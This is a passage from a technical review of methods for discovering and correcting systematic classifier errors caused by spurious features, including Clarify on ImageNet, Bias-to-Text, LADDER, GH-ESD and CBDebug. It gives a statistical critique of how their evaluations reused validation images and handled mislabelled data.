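Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, and researchers already knew their weak groups. ImageNet, the most widely used test for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, each with about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. At the user study's average of 2.7 minutes per class, a person would need 45 hours to review all 1,000. Lee and colleagues therefore used software to choose which classes to examine.

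### From a thousand classes to a hundred

1. The software drops every class in which the classifier's accuracy is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Each remaining class has between 10 and 40 errors among its 50 validation images, enough of both kinds to compare.
2. BLIP, a model that writes captions for pictures, describes each image in the remaining classes.
3. KeyBERT, a program that picks keywords out of text, takes up to 50 keywords per class from the captions.
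4. The software computes an Error Score for every keyword, ranks the classes by their best score and keeps the top 100.
5. The annotator works through those 100 classes on the usual page, which also shows ten of the suggested keywords as a starting point.

The filter can miss systematic errors. If a classifier gets 90% of a class right and all five errors show the same kind of picture, no annotator will see that class. The ranking also favours faults that a caption mentions and that CLIP can match.

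Lee and colleagues annotated the 100 classes themselves. They knew the system and what makes a phrase useful, so the results show what experts can do with it. They do not report how long the ImageNet annotation took.

### The 31 phrases and the reported gain

The work produced one phrase for each of 31 classes. Lee and colleagues describe "sliding door" in most detail. The classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but misclassified every picture of a sliding door on a car. The researchers attribute this to the training set, where "sliding door" pictures seldom show cars.

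Each phrase divides its class into a minority split, on which the classifier does worse, and a majority split. After standard training, accuracy on the minority splits averaged 21.1%. Retraining with the phrases raised this average to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%.

If the average minority split has 20 images, the 31 splits hold 620 images, and a gain of 7.6 points means about 47 more are classified correctly. A fall of 0.2 points over the 50,000 validation images is a net loss of 100 correct answers. The classifier would then have lost about 147 correct answers elsewhere to gain those 47.

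Lee and colleagues also tested the original classifier on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new pictures that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The classifier did worse on the minority split in all 31 classes on the validation images, and in 25 of them on ImageNet-V2. If the phrases were unrelated to the classifier's errors, it would have a roughly even chance of doing worse in each class, and would do worse in 25 or more about once in 2,300 tries. Most of the phrases therefore seem to describe weaknesses that persist in new pictures.

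This is the strongest evidence in the ImageNet study, but it concerns only the original classifier. Lee and colleagues report no ImageNet-V2 accuracy after retraining, so it is unknown whether the gain carries over to new pictures.

### Choosing and testing on the same images

Lee and colleagues state that they did all the annotation on the validation images. They then measured the retrained classifier on splits of those same images. In their appendix, they call this accuracy "held-out", which is true in the sense that the classifier never trained on the images. But the software had already used them to filter and rank the classes, and the annotators had used them to choose phrases and thresholds, so no images were left for an independent test of the gain.

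With 50 images per class, this matters a great deal. Take an invented class with 25 correct and 25 wrong predictions, and a phrase that has nothing to do with the mistakes. CLIP still ranks the 50 images by their similarity to the phrase, and the software still tries every threshold and keeps the best one. For a random ranking, the chance that the Error Score reaches k/25 or more is

$$P=\binom{50}{25-k}\Big/\binom{50}{25}$$

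About half of all useless phrases therefore score 0.16 or more, although they are meant to score 0. Trying more phrases raises the chance that at least one gets a high score.

| Error Score reached by chance | One useless phrase | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 or more | 8% | 56% | 98% |
| 0.40 or more | 1.8% | 16% | 59% |
| 0.48 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 13% |

The table treats the phrases as independent, but real keywords overlap ("robe" and "robes"), so 50 of them amount to fewer than 50 separate tries. However, the software ranks classes by their best keyword, which favours classes whose keywords scored high by chance.

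A phrase can get a convincing score of 0.40 by chance. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 50% whether or not the phrase matches an image. In a sample of 50 images, the phrase might still match 15 misclassified images and 5 correctly classified ones. Accuracy would then be 25% on this minority split of 20 images and 67% on the other 30, but the gap would disappear on new images.

The same luck can make retraining look useful. Of the 15 errors in the 20 matched images, 10 are expected and 5 are bad luck. Suppose retraining changes the classifier slightly, so that its answers on 4 of the 20 images are effectively redrawn at random. On average, it had 1 of those 4 right before and will have 2 right afterwards. Accuracy on the split rises from 25% to 30%, although retraining has corrected nothing.

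A gain of 7.6 points on a slice of 20 images is about one and a half images. Averaging over 31 classes removes much of the random noise, but not this effect, because it raises the figure in every class.

It is hard to say how much of the reported gain comes from this. The ImageNet-V2 result suggests that much of the gap between the splits is real. The retrained layer also uses the same CLIP features as before, so it may have changed few answers at random. Lee and colleagues could find out by testing the retrained classifier on ImageNet-V2, or by retraining with random splits of the same sizes and measuring the gain on those.

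### Spurious attributes, second objects and doubtful labels

Lee and colleagues call all 31 phrases spurious features. Sorting them by what they name gives a more mixed picture.

| What the phrase names | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The setting, or people in the picture | 10 | Partridge, "tall grass"; terrapin, "pond"; breastplate, "museum display" |
| Another object | 7 | Sliding door, "car"; space bar, "computer mouse"; lens cap, "camera equipment" |
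| The look or type of the object itself | 14 | Cup, "tea cup"; minivan, "black minivan"; mushroom, "red" |

A few phrases could go in more than one row. Only the first row closely resembles the water behind a waterbird. In the other two rows, the classifier's "mistake" may be a reasonable answer that the label doesn't allow.

The cause is the way ImageNet was labeled. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that software first proposed a label for each picture based on its source on the web, and paid workers then only confirmed that the named object was present. A photograph of a van with a sliding door passes this check as "sliding door", although "minivan" is also one of the 1,000 classes and fits just as well, so a classifier that predicts "minivan" is marked wrong.

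Kisel and colleagues show a picture from the "mouse" class that contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a laptop and a space bar. Clarify's phrase for "mouse" is "desk and laptop". "Space bar" is an even stranger class, since nearly every keyboard has one. A picture labelled "space bar" that also shows a computer mouse has at least three correct labels, counting the keyboard.

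Some of these errors may come from classes that overlap. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that every agaric is a mushroom, yet ImageNet has a class for each. Many red-capped mushrooms are agarics, which may be why "red" separates the errors in the "mushroom" class. ImageNet also has separate classes for bathtubs and tubs, although bathtubs are tubs. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) lists "rifle" and "assault rifle" as a pair that people have trouble telling apart, so Clarify's phrase "wooden barrel" may separate older rifles from military ones. "Projectile" overlaps so heavily with "missile" that Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) merged the two before counting errors in *When does dough become a bagel?*

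**Wrong labels.** An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues found that only 44% of the validation images labelled "weasel" are correctly labelled. Others show polecats, ferrets, minks, otters and badgers, so some of the errors that Clarify's phrase "snow weasel" is meant to explain may be correct identifications of another animal. Some labels are also doubtful for "sidewinder", whose phrase "sand" sounds like a clear reference to the background, and for "Saharan horned viper". Non-experts can hardly tell these two desert snakes apart, and Volkov and colleagues found a sidewinder labelled as the viper.

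These cases are common enough to affect the whole study. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% had a wrong label and 33.3% showed objects from more than one class. Wrong labels are more common among a classifier's errors, because a classifier that recognises the object correctly is still marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect with the new labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. By Guo's count, 11.1% of all the images had a wrong label, compared with 28% of those that one ResNet-50 classifier got wrong and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. An annotator who looks for a pattern in the errors will therefore see a higher share of wrong labels than in the full validation set.

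Vasudevan and colleagues give the best estimate of how many of a classifier's mistakes come from spurious attributes. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes of a large classifier on 20,000 validation images that already had multiple accepted labels. They judged that 298 were not clear mistakes. Of the other 378, they attributed 78.3% to confusion between similar things and 13.8% to spurious correlations. The spurious correlations therefore account for about 52 errors, or one in 13 of the apparent mistakes. Their classifier was more accurate than most, and a weaker one might rely on spurious correlations more often.

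Some of Clarify's desk phrases may still describe real shortcuts. In one error that the reviewers attributed to a spurious correlation, the classifier predicted "desktop computer" for a picture of a mouse, a desk and a monitor, though no desktop computer was visible. The phrase "monitor on a desk" could cover both this kind of error and pictures where "desk" was an acceptable answer. Distinguishing them requires checking the individual predictions.

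The difference affects retraining. If the phrase is "car", Clarify gives more weight to training pictures of vans labelled "sliding door". The classifier learns to prefer one correct answer over another, and accuracy on the minority split rises. Similar pictures labelled "minivan" may then be counted as errors. This could explain part of the 0.2% fall in overall accuracy, though Lee and colleagues don't report the fall by class.

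### Splitting the data to avoid the trap

ImageNet's training set is large enough to supply images for annotation, so the validation images are not needed for this. An engineer about to train a classifier could proceed as follows.

1. Set aside 200 of the roughly 1,300 training images in each class before training. Use 100 of them for discovery and 100 for confirmation, and keep the 50 validation images for the final test.
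2. Keep near-identical pictures together in one part, and remove exact copies of training images from the final test. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 "planetarium" validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. They also confirmed that 797 validation images are exact copies of training images with a different label.
3. Train the classifier on the rest. Filter the classes, extract keywords, write phrases and set thresholds on the discovery images only, and record how many phrases were tried.
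4. Apply each phrase, with its threshold unchanged, to the confirmation images. Drop the phrase if the gap between the two slices disappears.
5. Look at the remaining errors in the harder slice. If most of them have a wrong label, or if the predicted object is in the picture, correct the labels or accept several answers instead of reweighting.
6. Retrain with the phrases that are left. Retrain a second copy with random splits of the same sizes, as a control.
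7. Test the original classifier, the retrained one and the control once on the validation images. Report the number of images in each split, and score the answers both with the original labels and with the multiple labels that Volkov and colleagues have published.

The larger discovery set already removes much of the problem. With 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions instead of 25 of each, the chance that the best of 50 useless phrases scores 0.40 or more falls from 59% to about 1.4%.

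Someone whose classifier has already trained on every training image could use the validation images for annotation and ImageNet-V2, which has ten pictures per class, for testing. The 31 classes would have 310 test pictures, with perhaps 120 in the minority splits. A gain of 7.6 points on those 120 would mean about nine more correct pictures, which is enough to estimate a rough average over all the classes but too few to judge any single phrase.

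Training and validation images also differ in some classes. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. A phrase that holds up in step 4 may therefore match hardly any validation images. In that case, the engineer should report that the phrase couldn't be tested and leave the threshold unchanged, because adjusting it to the validation images would bring back the original problem.

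## How automated pipelines write the description

In the ImageNet study, BLIP and KeyBERT did part of the annotator's work by suggesting keywords. In an automated pipeline, software does all of that work, writing the description, scoring it and applying it to the images.

Domino, which Johnson and colleagues used only to pick images for their students, was an early method for describing errors automatically. It groups images by their position in CLIP's embedding space, their class label and the classifier's prediction, then describes each group with the text closest to its average position. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* that such methods choose from a fixed vocabulary. The nearest entry can be nonsense, such as "mammoth" for a set of birds. Domino doesn't retrain the classifier.

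### Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions

Kim and colleagues' system, Bias-to-Text, takes its words from the images instead of from a fixed list. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

1. The software collects the validation images of one class that the classifier got wrong. ClipCap, a captioning model, writes a sentence about each.
2. YAKE, a keyword program, extracts up to 20 keywords of one to three words from the captions.
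3. CLIP scores each keyword by comparing it with the wrong and the correct images. Keywords that score above 1.0 go forward.
4. CLIP compares every training image with texts that contain the keywords, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and assigns the image to the group with the closest text.
5. Group DRO trains the network with these estimated group labels.

The score in step 3 is a difference between two averages:

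$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim(a, D) is the average cosine similarity between keyword a and the images in set D. "Bird" scores about 0 because it fits both sets equally well, while "bamboo" scores 2.85. The published scores must be on a larger scale than the formula gives, probably 100 times larger, because two cosines can't differ by more than 2.

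This score is closely related to Clarify's Error Score. In the invented class used earlier, "forest" matched 8 of 10 wrong images and 4 of 40 correct ones, for an Error Score of 0.70. Suppose CLIP gives every matching image a similarity of 0.25 and every other image 0.20. The averages are then 0.240 for the wrong images and 0.205 for the correct ones. Their difference, 0.035, is the Error Score times the 0.05 gap between the two similarities. The keyword score needs no threshold, but it can be higher for one word than for another just because CLIP's similarity gap is wider for that word.

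Step 4 also differs from Clarify in that Bias-to-Text labels the images of all classes by choosing between competing texts, instead of splitting one class with a threshold. For CelebA, it chooses between texts with "man" or "male" and texts with no group name. For Waterbirds, it chooses between land and water. The keyword "forest" came from the misclassified waterbirds, and "ocean" came from the misclassified landbirds. Kim and colleagues describe no automatic rule for merging the keywords into two backgrounds, so someone who knew the dataset probably did it.

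The process takes little computing time. On one graphics card, captioning the 19,867 CelebA validation images took about 30 minutes, extracting keywords took 5 seconds and scoring them took 33 seconds.

### Does a high keyword score mark a real weakness?

To test the score, Kim and colleagues also computed the AUROC for each keyword of the waterbird class, which here is the chance that a correctly classified waterbird is more similar to the keyword than a misclassified one. A value of 0.5 means the keyword is uninformative, and "bamboo" had 0.29. Across the keywords, the score and the AUROC had a correlation of −0.95, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

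The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same CLIP similarities to the same images. One compares the averages of those similarities and the other compares their ranks, so they would agree closely even if CLIP had matched the word to the wrong pictures.

An appendix to the same paper allows a more independent check. It lists 20 keywords for waterbirds with the classifier's accuracy on a subset of images for each, apparently those whose captions contain the word. The correlation between score and accuracy, calculated from that list, is only −0.06. It is about −0.40 without two keywords that have 0% accuracy and were probably tested on very few images. The classifier is less accurate on images for the four highest-scoring keywords ("forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch"), at 36% to 63% compared with 75.6% for the whole class, but the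 score predicts accuracy poorly among the other 16.

The strongest keywords don't depend much on the captioning model. Kim and colleagues tried five models, and all five produced "man" for CelebA, and "forest", "bamboo" and "beach" for Waterbirds. Only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake".

### Accuracy after retraining with keywords

Kim and colleagues retrained a whole ResNet-50 network and tested it on images that they had not used to find the keywords. The table also includes JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the images that the first network got wrong.

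| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| JTT | 83.8% | 89.3% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO, labels from Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The estimated labels did as well as the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated labels did slightly better because the true labels contain errors. This explanation is unlikely for Waterbirds, whose makers pasted in the backgrounds themselves. The leads of 0.8 and 0.4 points are smaller than the variation between runs of group DRO with true labels (1.3 and 1.5 points), and Kim and colleagues took the comparison figures from an earlier paper.

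They also tried eight combinations of training settings and picked the combination and training epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images. They don't say whether they used true group labels to define the groups. If so, the result relies on labels that a new dataset wouldn't have.

These accuracies are higher than Clarify's on Waterbirds, but Clarify retrained only a linear layer on CLIP's features, so the difference doesn't measure who writes better descriptions.

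The pipeline also worked on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Bias-to-Text found "street" and "parked" for the misclassified cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for the dogs. When the rare groups had 12% of the weight, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.0% to 74.5%, compared with 77.8% using true labels. In a version with ten classes, the gain was only 1.5 points, but using true labels gave a gain of 0.2 points.

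Kim and colleagues argue that a meaningless keyword does no harm because it splits the data at random. When they added "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy barely changed (90.4% and 90.0%). But CelebA has more than 24,000 blond training images, so even a random subset is large, and a class with 50 images would be a harder test.

### LADDER: sentences and a language model

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) has a language model read whole sentences instead of keywords, which can't express that one object stands to the left of another. It also reverses the search by looking for what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

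1. The software fits a linear map from the classifier's internal features to CLIP's image space, so that text can describe what the classifier itself represents.
2. For one class, it averages the mapped features of the correct images and subtracts the average for the wrong ones.
3. It retrieves the sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports: 200 for ordinary photographs, 100 for medical images.
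4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, but sees no images, and writes hypotheses such as "biased toward the presence of boats". It adds five test sentences to each.
5. CLIP compares the images with the average of the five test sentences. If the images that lack the attribute have an error rate at least 10% above that of the class, they form an error slice.
6. The software gives each held-out image a yes-or-no label for each attribute, which Ghosh and colleagues call a pseudo-label.
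7. For each hypothesis, it builds a set of images balanced by these labels and retrains the last layer on it, as in DFR. The result is one last layer, or head, per hypothesis.
8. For a new image, it finds the hypothesis whose sentences fit the image best and classifies the image with that head.

For example, a picture of a bird beside a boat goes to the head trained on data balanced for boats. If a picture contains two misleading cues, the selected head may correct for only one.

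Anyone who reimplements step 6 should check the cut-off. The software converts the similarity into a probability and answers yes if the probability is above 0.5. With the usual conversion, any similarity above 0 gets a yes. CLIP rarely gives an image and a text a negative similarity, so nearly every image would get a yes unless the similarities were centred first.

Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show what sentences add. They placed a yellow box and a red box on every bird picture. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training images of one class, and the positions were random in the other class. LADDER's first hypothesis was about the relative position of the boxes. But the captions, written by GPT-4o, described the positions, so the test shows that the language model can spot such a pattern when the captions mention it.

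### LADDER's results on photographs and medical images

Three of LADDER's six datasets are medical. NIH ChestX-ray has 112,120 X-rays, and the task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many patients with pneumothorax already have a chest tube, which is the treatment, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. RSNA-Mammo has mammograms from 11,913 patients, 486 of them with cancer, and VinDr-Mammo has 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 examinations in Vietnam. In both mammogram sets, Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications, small deposits of calcium, as the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which for the medical sets is accuracy on patients who have the disease but not the shortcut.

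| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER beats DFR in every column even though DFR uses true group labels. Ghosh and colleagues report a relative improvement of 21.1% on VinDr, which is a gain of 14.4 points. On the medical datasets, almost every method has a reported standard deviation of 0.0, supposedly over three runs with different random seeds. Real runs are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the chance variation on these datasets is unknown.

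The pneumothorax classifier used chest tubes as a shortcut. In LADDER's slices, it was right on about 98% of patients with chest tubes and 31% of those without. The 31% is far below the 60.3% in the table, probably because LADDER's slice and the annotated group contain different patients.

Calcifications are a doubtful example of a shortcut, since they can be a sign of breast cancer. A radiologist would want a classifier to use them but also to find cancers without them. The colour yellow, one of LADDER's hypotheses for landbirds, is similarly doubtful, since it helps to identify some species. Ghosh and colleagues expect experts such as clinicians to check the hypotheses before retraining.

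LADDER also works on image metadata. Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model a list of each mammogram's metadata, such as the patient's age and the scanner settings. The resulting hypotheses pointed to gaps of 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness. A description of the visible image would probably not reveal the second gap.

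On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, LADDER left smaller gaps than the older Last Layer Ensemble. When both cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with LADDER and 5.8 with Last Layer Ensemble. But LADDER started from 92.2% and Last Layer Ensemble from 95.2%. If the gaps are measured from those levels, as is usual for this dataset, Last Layer Ensemble was more accurate on the pictures that matter most, those with two misleading cues, at 89.4% compared with 88.4% for LADDER.

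Ghosh and colleagues estimate that using language models cost about $28 for all their experiments, which covered many kinds of network. For one classifier on each of the six datasets, GPT-4o cost $2.51 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.17, for about the same amount of text. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice among four language models made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy. These costs exclude the captions, the linear map and the retraining.

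### From tags to testable sentences

Newer pipelines change how the software forms a description and how it checks one. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HiBug2 as using a vision-language model to tag each object in an image with details such as its colour or whether something covers it. HiBug2 then searches for combinations of tags that are associated with errors. SafeFix repairs weak features with generated images and then retrains the classifier.

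GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Apple, replaces the tags with full sentences. It is mainly for object detection, where the classifier must also find the object, but it works on whole images too. A language model lists conditions that could make the task hard, without seeing any data. A vision-language model also captions regions of sample images, and the language model turns details that recur in the captions into further hypotheses. An example is "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which tags would reduce to "bicycle" and "occluded".

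For each hypothesis h and image region u, the software asks a vision-language model whether the sentence is true. It turns the model's raw preferences for the two answers, z(yes) and z(no), into a score between 0 and 1:

$$c^{(h)}(u)=\frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})}+e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

The software then keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the regions that score above 0.5, fits a line to one stretch of the list after another, and uses the steepest slope. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors didn't rise steadily. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes chance patterns more likely to pass, especially because a stretch may contain only five regions. However, a stricter version based on rank correlation did about equally well, which suggests that the rule did little harm in this evaluation.

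The test was a new benchmark of about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these categories. Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 on the same data.

| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Slices proposed | 3,666 | 102 |
| Proposed slices that relate to a true one | 36% | 74% |
| True slices found | 71% | 90% |
| Correct matches among a slice's top ten | 63% | 73% |

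The difference in the number of slices matters most to whoever reads them. Changing HiBug2's language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro left its top-ten figure at 63%, so a better language model alone may not close the gap.

The benchmark suits GH-ESD in some ways. Researchers wrote the true slices as sentences, the form GH-ESD produces. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which slices were related. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the 21 patterns with the right answer, so the data contain no errors without a pattern, though real classifiers make many of them.

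Most of GH-ESD's success came from conditions that the language model listed before it was given any data. These conditions alone reached 62% on the top-ten measure, compared with 21% for the hypotheses drawn from the images and 73% for both together. A language model can apparently predict many of the likely failures for familiar objects, but it may be worse at predicting those caused by a quirk of one dataset, such as a shop's own photo studio.

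Zhang and colleagues then used the bicycle hypothesis to find similar training images, gave those images more weight and trained a detector further with a form of group DRO. Its average precision on bicycles, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images without the hypothesis reached 28.6. They used HiBug2 only to find slices and did not test retraining with its tags.

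They also compared several pipelines on image classification, each over ten runs. LADDER reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, a little below its original results. GH-ESD reached 90.4% and 88.2%, but its leads over LADDER are within the run-to-run variation. Domino was level with the others on Waterbirds, at 89.8%, despite its weak descriptions, because the retraining used only its slices. It fell behind on CelebA, at 82.7%.

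### Typical errors

Some keywords from the captions of misclassified images only restate the class, such as "bird" and "species" for birds, or "hair" and "face" for blond people. The subtraction in Bias-to-Text removes most of these words.

The pipeline doesn't remove words for the class that the classifier chose by mistake. For ImageNet's "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment that the classifier mistook for swings, the highest-scoring keyword was "swings", which restates the error without explaining it. Such a keyword can also be a sign of wrong labels. Kim and colleagues found the keyword "bee" in the class "fly" and saw that the pictures did show bees.

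Some slices in the waterbirds list may contain only one to three images. Accuracy is exactly 0% for "great bird", 50% for "large bird" and 66.7% for "snow", and one, two and three images would be enough to produce these figures. Kim and colleagues don't give the counts.

One of their main examples has the same weakness. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes, the classifier recognized 0% of the wardrobes matching the keyword "cave". Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poor households often stand in dark places. But the accuracy for all wardrobes is 60.7%, which 17 correct out of 28 would give, so "cave" may describe a single photograph. The one they show is from Tanzania, and its caption reads "the cave is full of surprises". Software could avoid this by discarding keywords that match fewer than about ten images and printing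 the count next to each score.

A pipeline can't find what its captions leave out, and it repeats their mistakes. The top keyword for misclassified landbirds was "seagull", although no landbird is a gull. The captioning model had evidently made the same mistake as the classifier and inferred the type of bird from the water in the picture. The error was harmless here because "seagull" still picked out pictures with water, but a person who read the keyword would look for the wrong fault.

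On specialised images, the captions may be useless. ClipCap described a chest X-ray as a broken nose, and aerial photographs as a city from the air, which is true of nearly all of them. LADDER avoids this by using radiology reports and versions of CLIP made for X-rays and mammograms, but it depends on suitable text being available. For X-rays, real reports led to better results than model-written reports. For mammograms, Ghosh and colleagues used template sentences that a radiologist helped write, covering a set list of findings such as masses, asymmetry and calcifications, and this list already included the shortcut they were looking for.

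## Choosing a person, a pipeline or both

Pipelines produce keywords that a person looking at the pictures would reject, but people write useless phrases too, and their time costs money. A direct comparison covers the 31 ImageNet classes for which Lee and colleagues had written phrases.

### Human phrases against Bias-to-Text

Lee and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on the same classes and took the highest-scoring keyword for each. They split each class by its keyword, retrained with the reweighting procedure they had used for their own phrases, and measured accuracy on the minority splits.

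| Average accuracy on the minority splits | Human phrase | Bias-to-Text's top keyword |
|---|---|---|
| After standard training | 21.1% | 45.2% |
| After retraining | 28.7% | 44.3% |

The images that matched the keywords were much easier than those that matched the human phrases, so retraining had less to correct. The human phrase was never Bias-to-Text's top keyword and was among its top ten for only 5 of the 31 classes.

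The keywords for five of the classes suggest what went wrong. Each number in brackets shows how many images with that keyword in the caption the classifier got right.

| Class | Human phrase | Bias-to-Text's three highest-scoring keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | "shining" | "street lamp" (0 of 1), "lamp" (4 of 6), "top" (0 of 1) |
| Academic gown | "many people in robes" | "person" (6 of 24), "photo" (3 of 11), "graduate" (2 of 15) |
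| Loupe | "person holding a magnifying glass" | "black" (0 of 4), "camera" (2 of 7), "book" (1 of 3) |
| Rifle | "wooden barrel" | "person" (2 of 14), "soldier" (0 of 8), "project picture" (0 of 3) |
| Bighorn | "rocky hillside" | "goat" (1 of 17), "sheep" (0 of 9), "mountain goat" (0 of 2) |

Lee and colleagues point out that many keywords nearly restate the class, such as "goat" for a bighorn sheep, and that others describe only a few images. Of the 60 keywords they list for six classes, 26 appear in the captions of three images or fewer.

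Some keywords are better than this suggests. The classifier misclassified all eight rifle pictures with "soldier" in the caption, so "soldier" could be a more useful clue than "wooden barrel". Someone reading the list could have followed it up, but the comparison tested only the top keyword, "person".

The comparison covers only the 31 classes in which people had found something to describe. It can't show whether Bias-to-Text would have done well in any of the other 69 classes that Lee and colleagues examined. Comparing both methods on all 100 would have been fairer.

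Lee and colleagues also chose their phrases on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. They could keep the phrase with the highest Error Score, which measures nearly the same thing as the accuracy gap between the two splits. Bias-to-Text used those images too, but it ranks keywords by average similarity, so part of the human phrases' 24-point advantage is probably luck. The ImageNet-V2 test suggests that a good part of it is real, but Lee and colleagues report no such test for the keywords.

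Taking the top keyword in every class also made Bias-to-Text propose keywords that it would normally have rejected. The best scores were 0.51 for academic gowns and 0.01 for loupes, both below its usual cut-off of 1.0.

Bias-to-Text also ranked a potentially useful keyword last. Of the ten keywords listed for loupes, "magnifying glass" had the lowest score, −6.19, because it fits the correctly classified images much better than the errors. That score is by far the largest in magnitude in the published lists. A strongly negative keyword could be as useful for retraining as a positive one, much as "water" was for waterbirds.

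Software also helped the people by suggesting ten keywords per class. Lee and colleagues don't say how many of the 31 phrases came from these suggestions. They could have measured what the person added by also testing the software's highest-scoring keyword for each class. Without that test, the comparison is between a person helped by one pipeline and a different pipeline working alone.

Bias-to-Text dates from early 2023, and its captioning model, ClipCap, from 2021. LADDER and GH-ESD use far stronger language models and work with whole sentences, which should reduce the number of keywords like "top" and "photo". However, their evaluations compared them only with other software, so they don't show whether a newer pipeline would match the human phrases.

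### Students and a language model judging the same concepts

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compared people and a language model on the easier task of recognising unwanted features in a ready-made list.

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a set of understandable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor", and predicts the class from those scores alone. Anyone can then see which concepts the classifier relies on and mark the ones it should ignore. Enouen and Galhotra used two such models. Post-hoc CBM uses roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200 visual concepts and shows each one as a set of similar patches from training images.

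Six computer science graduate students marked unwanted concepts in both models for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo did the same for Post-hoc CBM, judging each concept by its name alone.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, then turns the marks into information about individual images:

1. The software records how strongly each training image shows each marked concept.
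2. It makes a copy of these records in which the class labels are shuffled, so that the concepts no longer go with any class.
3. It trains a small predictor to tell real records from shuffled ones. If the predictor gives a probability η that an image's record is shuffled, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
4. It blends unwanted concepts into images with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.
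5. It retrains the model on the altered images with these weights.

The weights end up close to what group labels would give. With one student's marks on Waterbirds, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. The 56 images of waterbirds on land then have about 39% of their class's total weight, up from 5%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The removal column gives the result of deleting the concepts that the students marked, without retraining.

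| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Retrained, students' marks | Retrained, GPT-3.5-turbo's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% | not tested |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% | not tested |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well as the students. It scored 6.4 points higher on Waterbirds and 1.8 lower on MetaShift, but its lead on Waterbirds was smaller than the standard deviation of the students' results, which was 16.2 points. Enouen and Galhotra also used the language model on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3% and average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

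Removing concepts without retraining made the model worse in Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model, with so few concepts, had made too little use of the helpful ones and had little left to rely on after the removal.

Two students judged each trained model. They agreed on PIP-Net's image patches 97.9% of the time for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on Post-hoc CBM's words only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. Enouen and Galhotra don't say how they measured agreement. If they counted every yes-or-no decision, the Post-hoc CBM figures are close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

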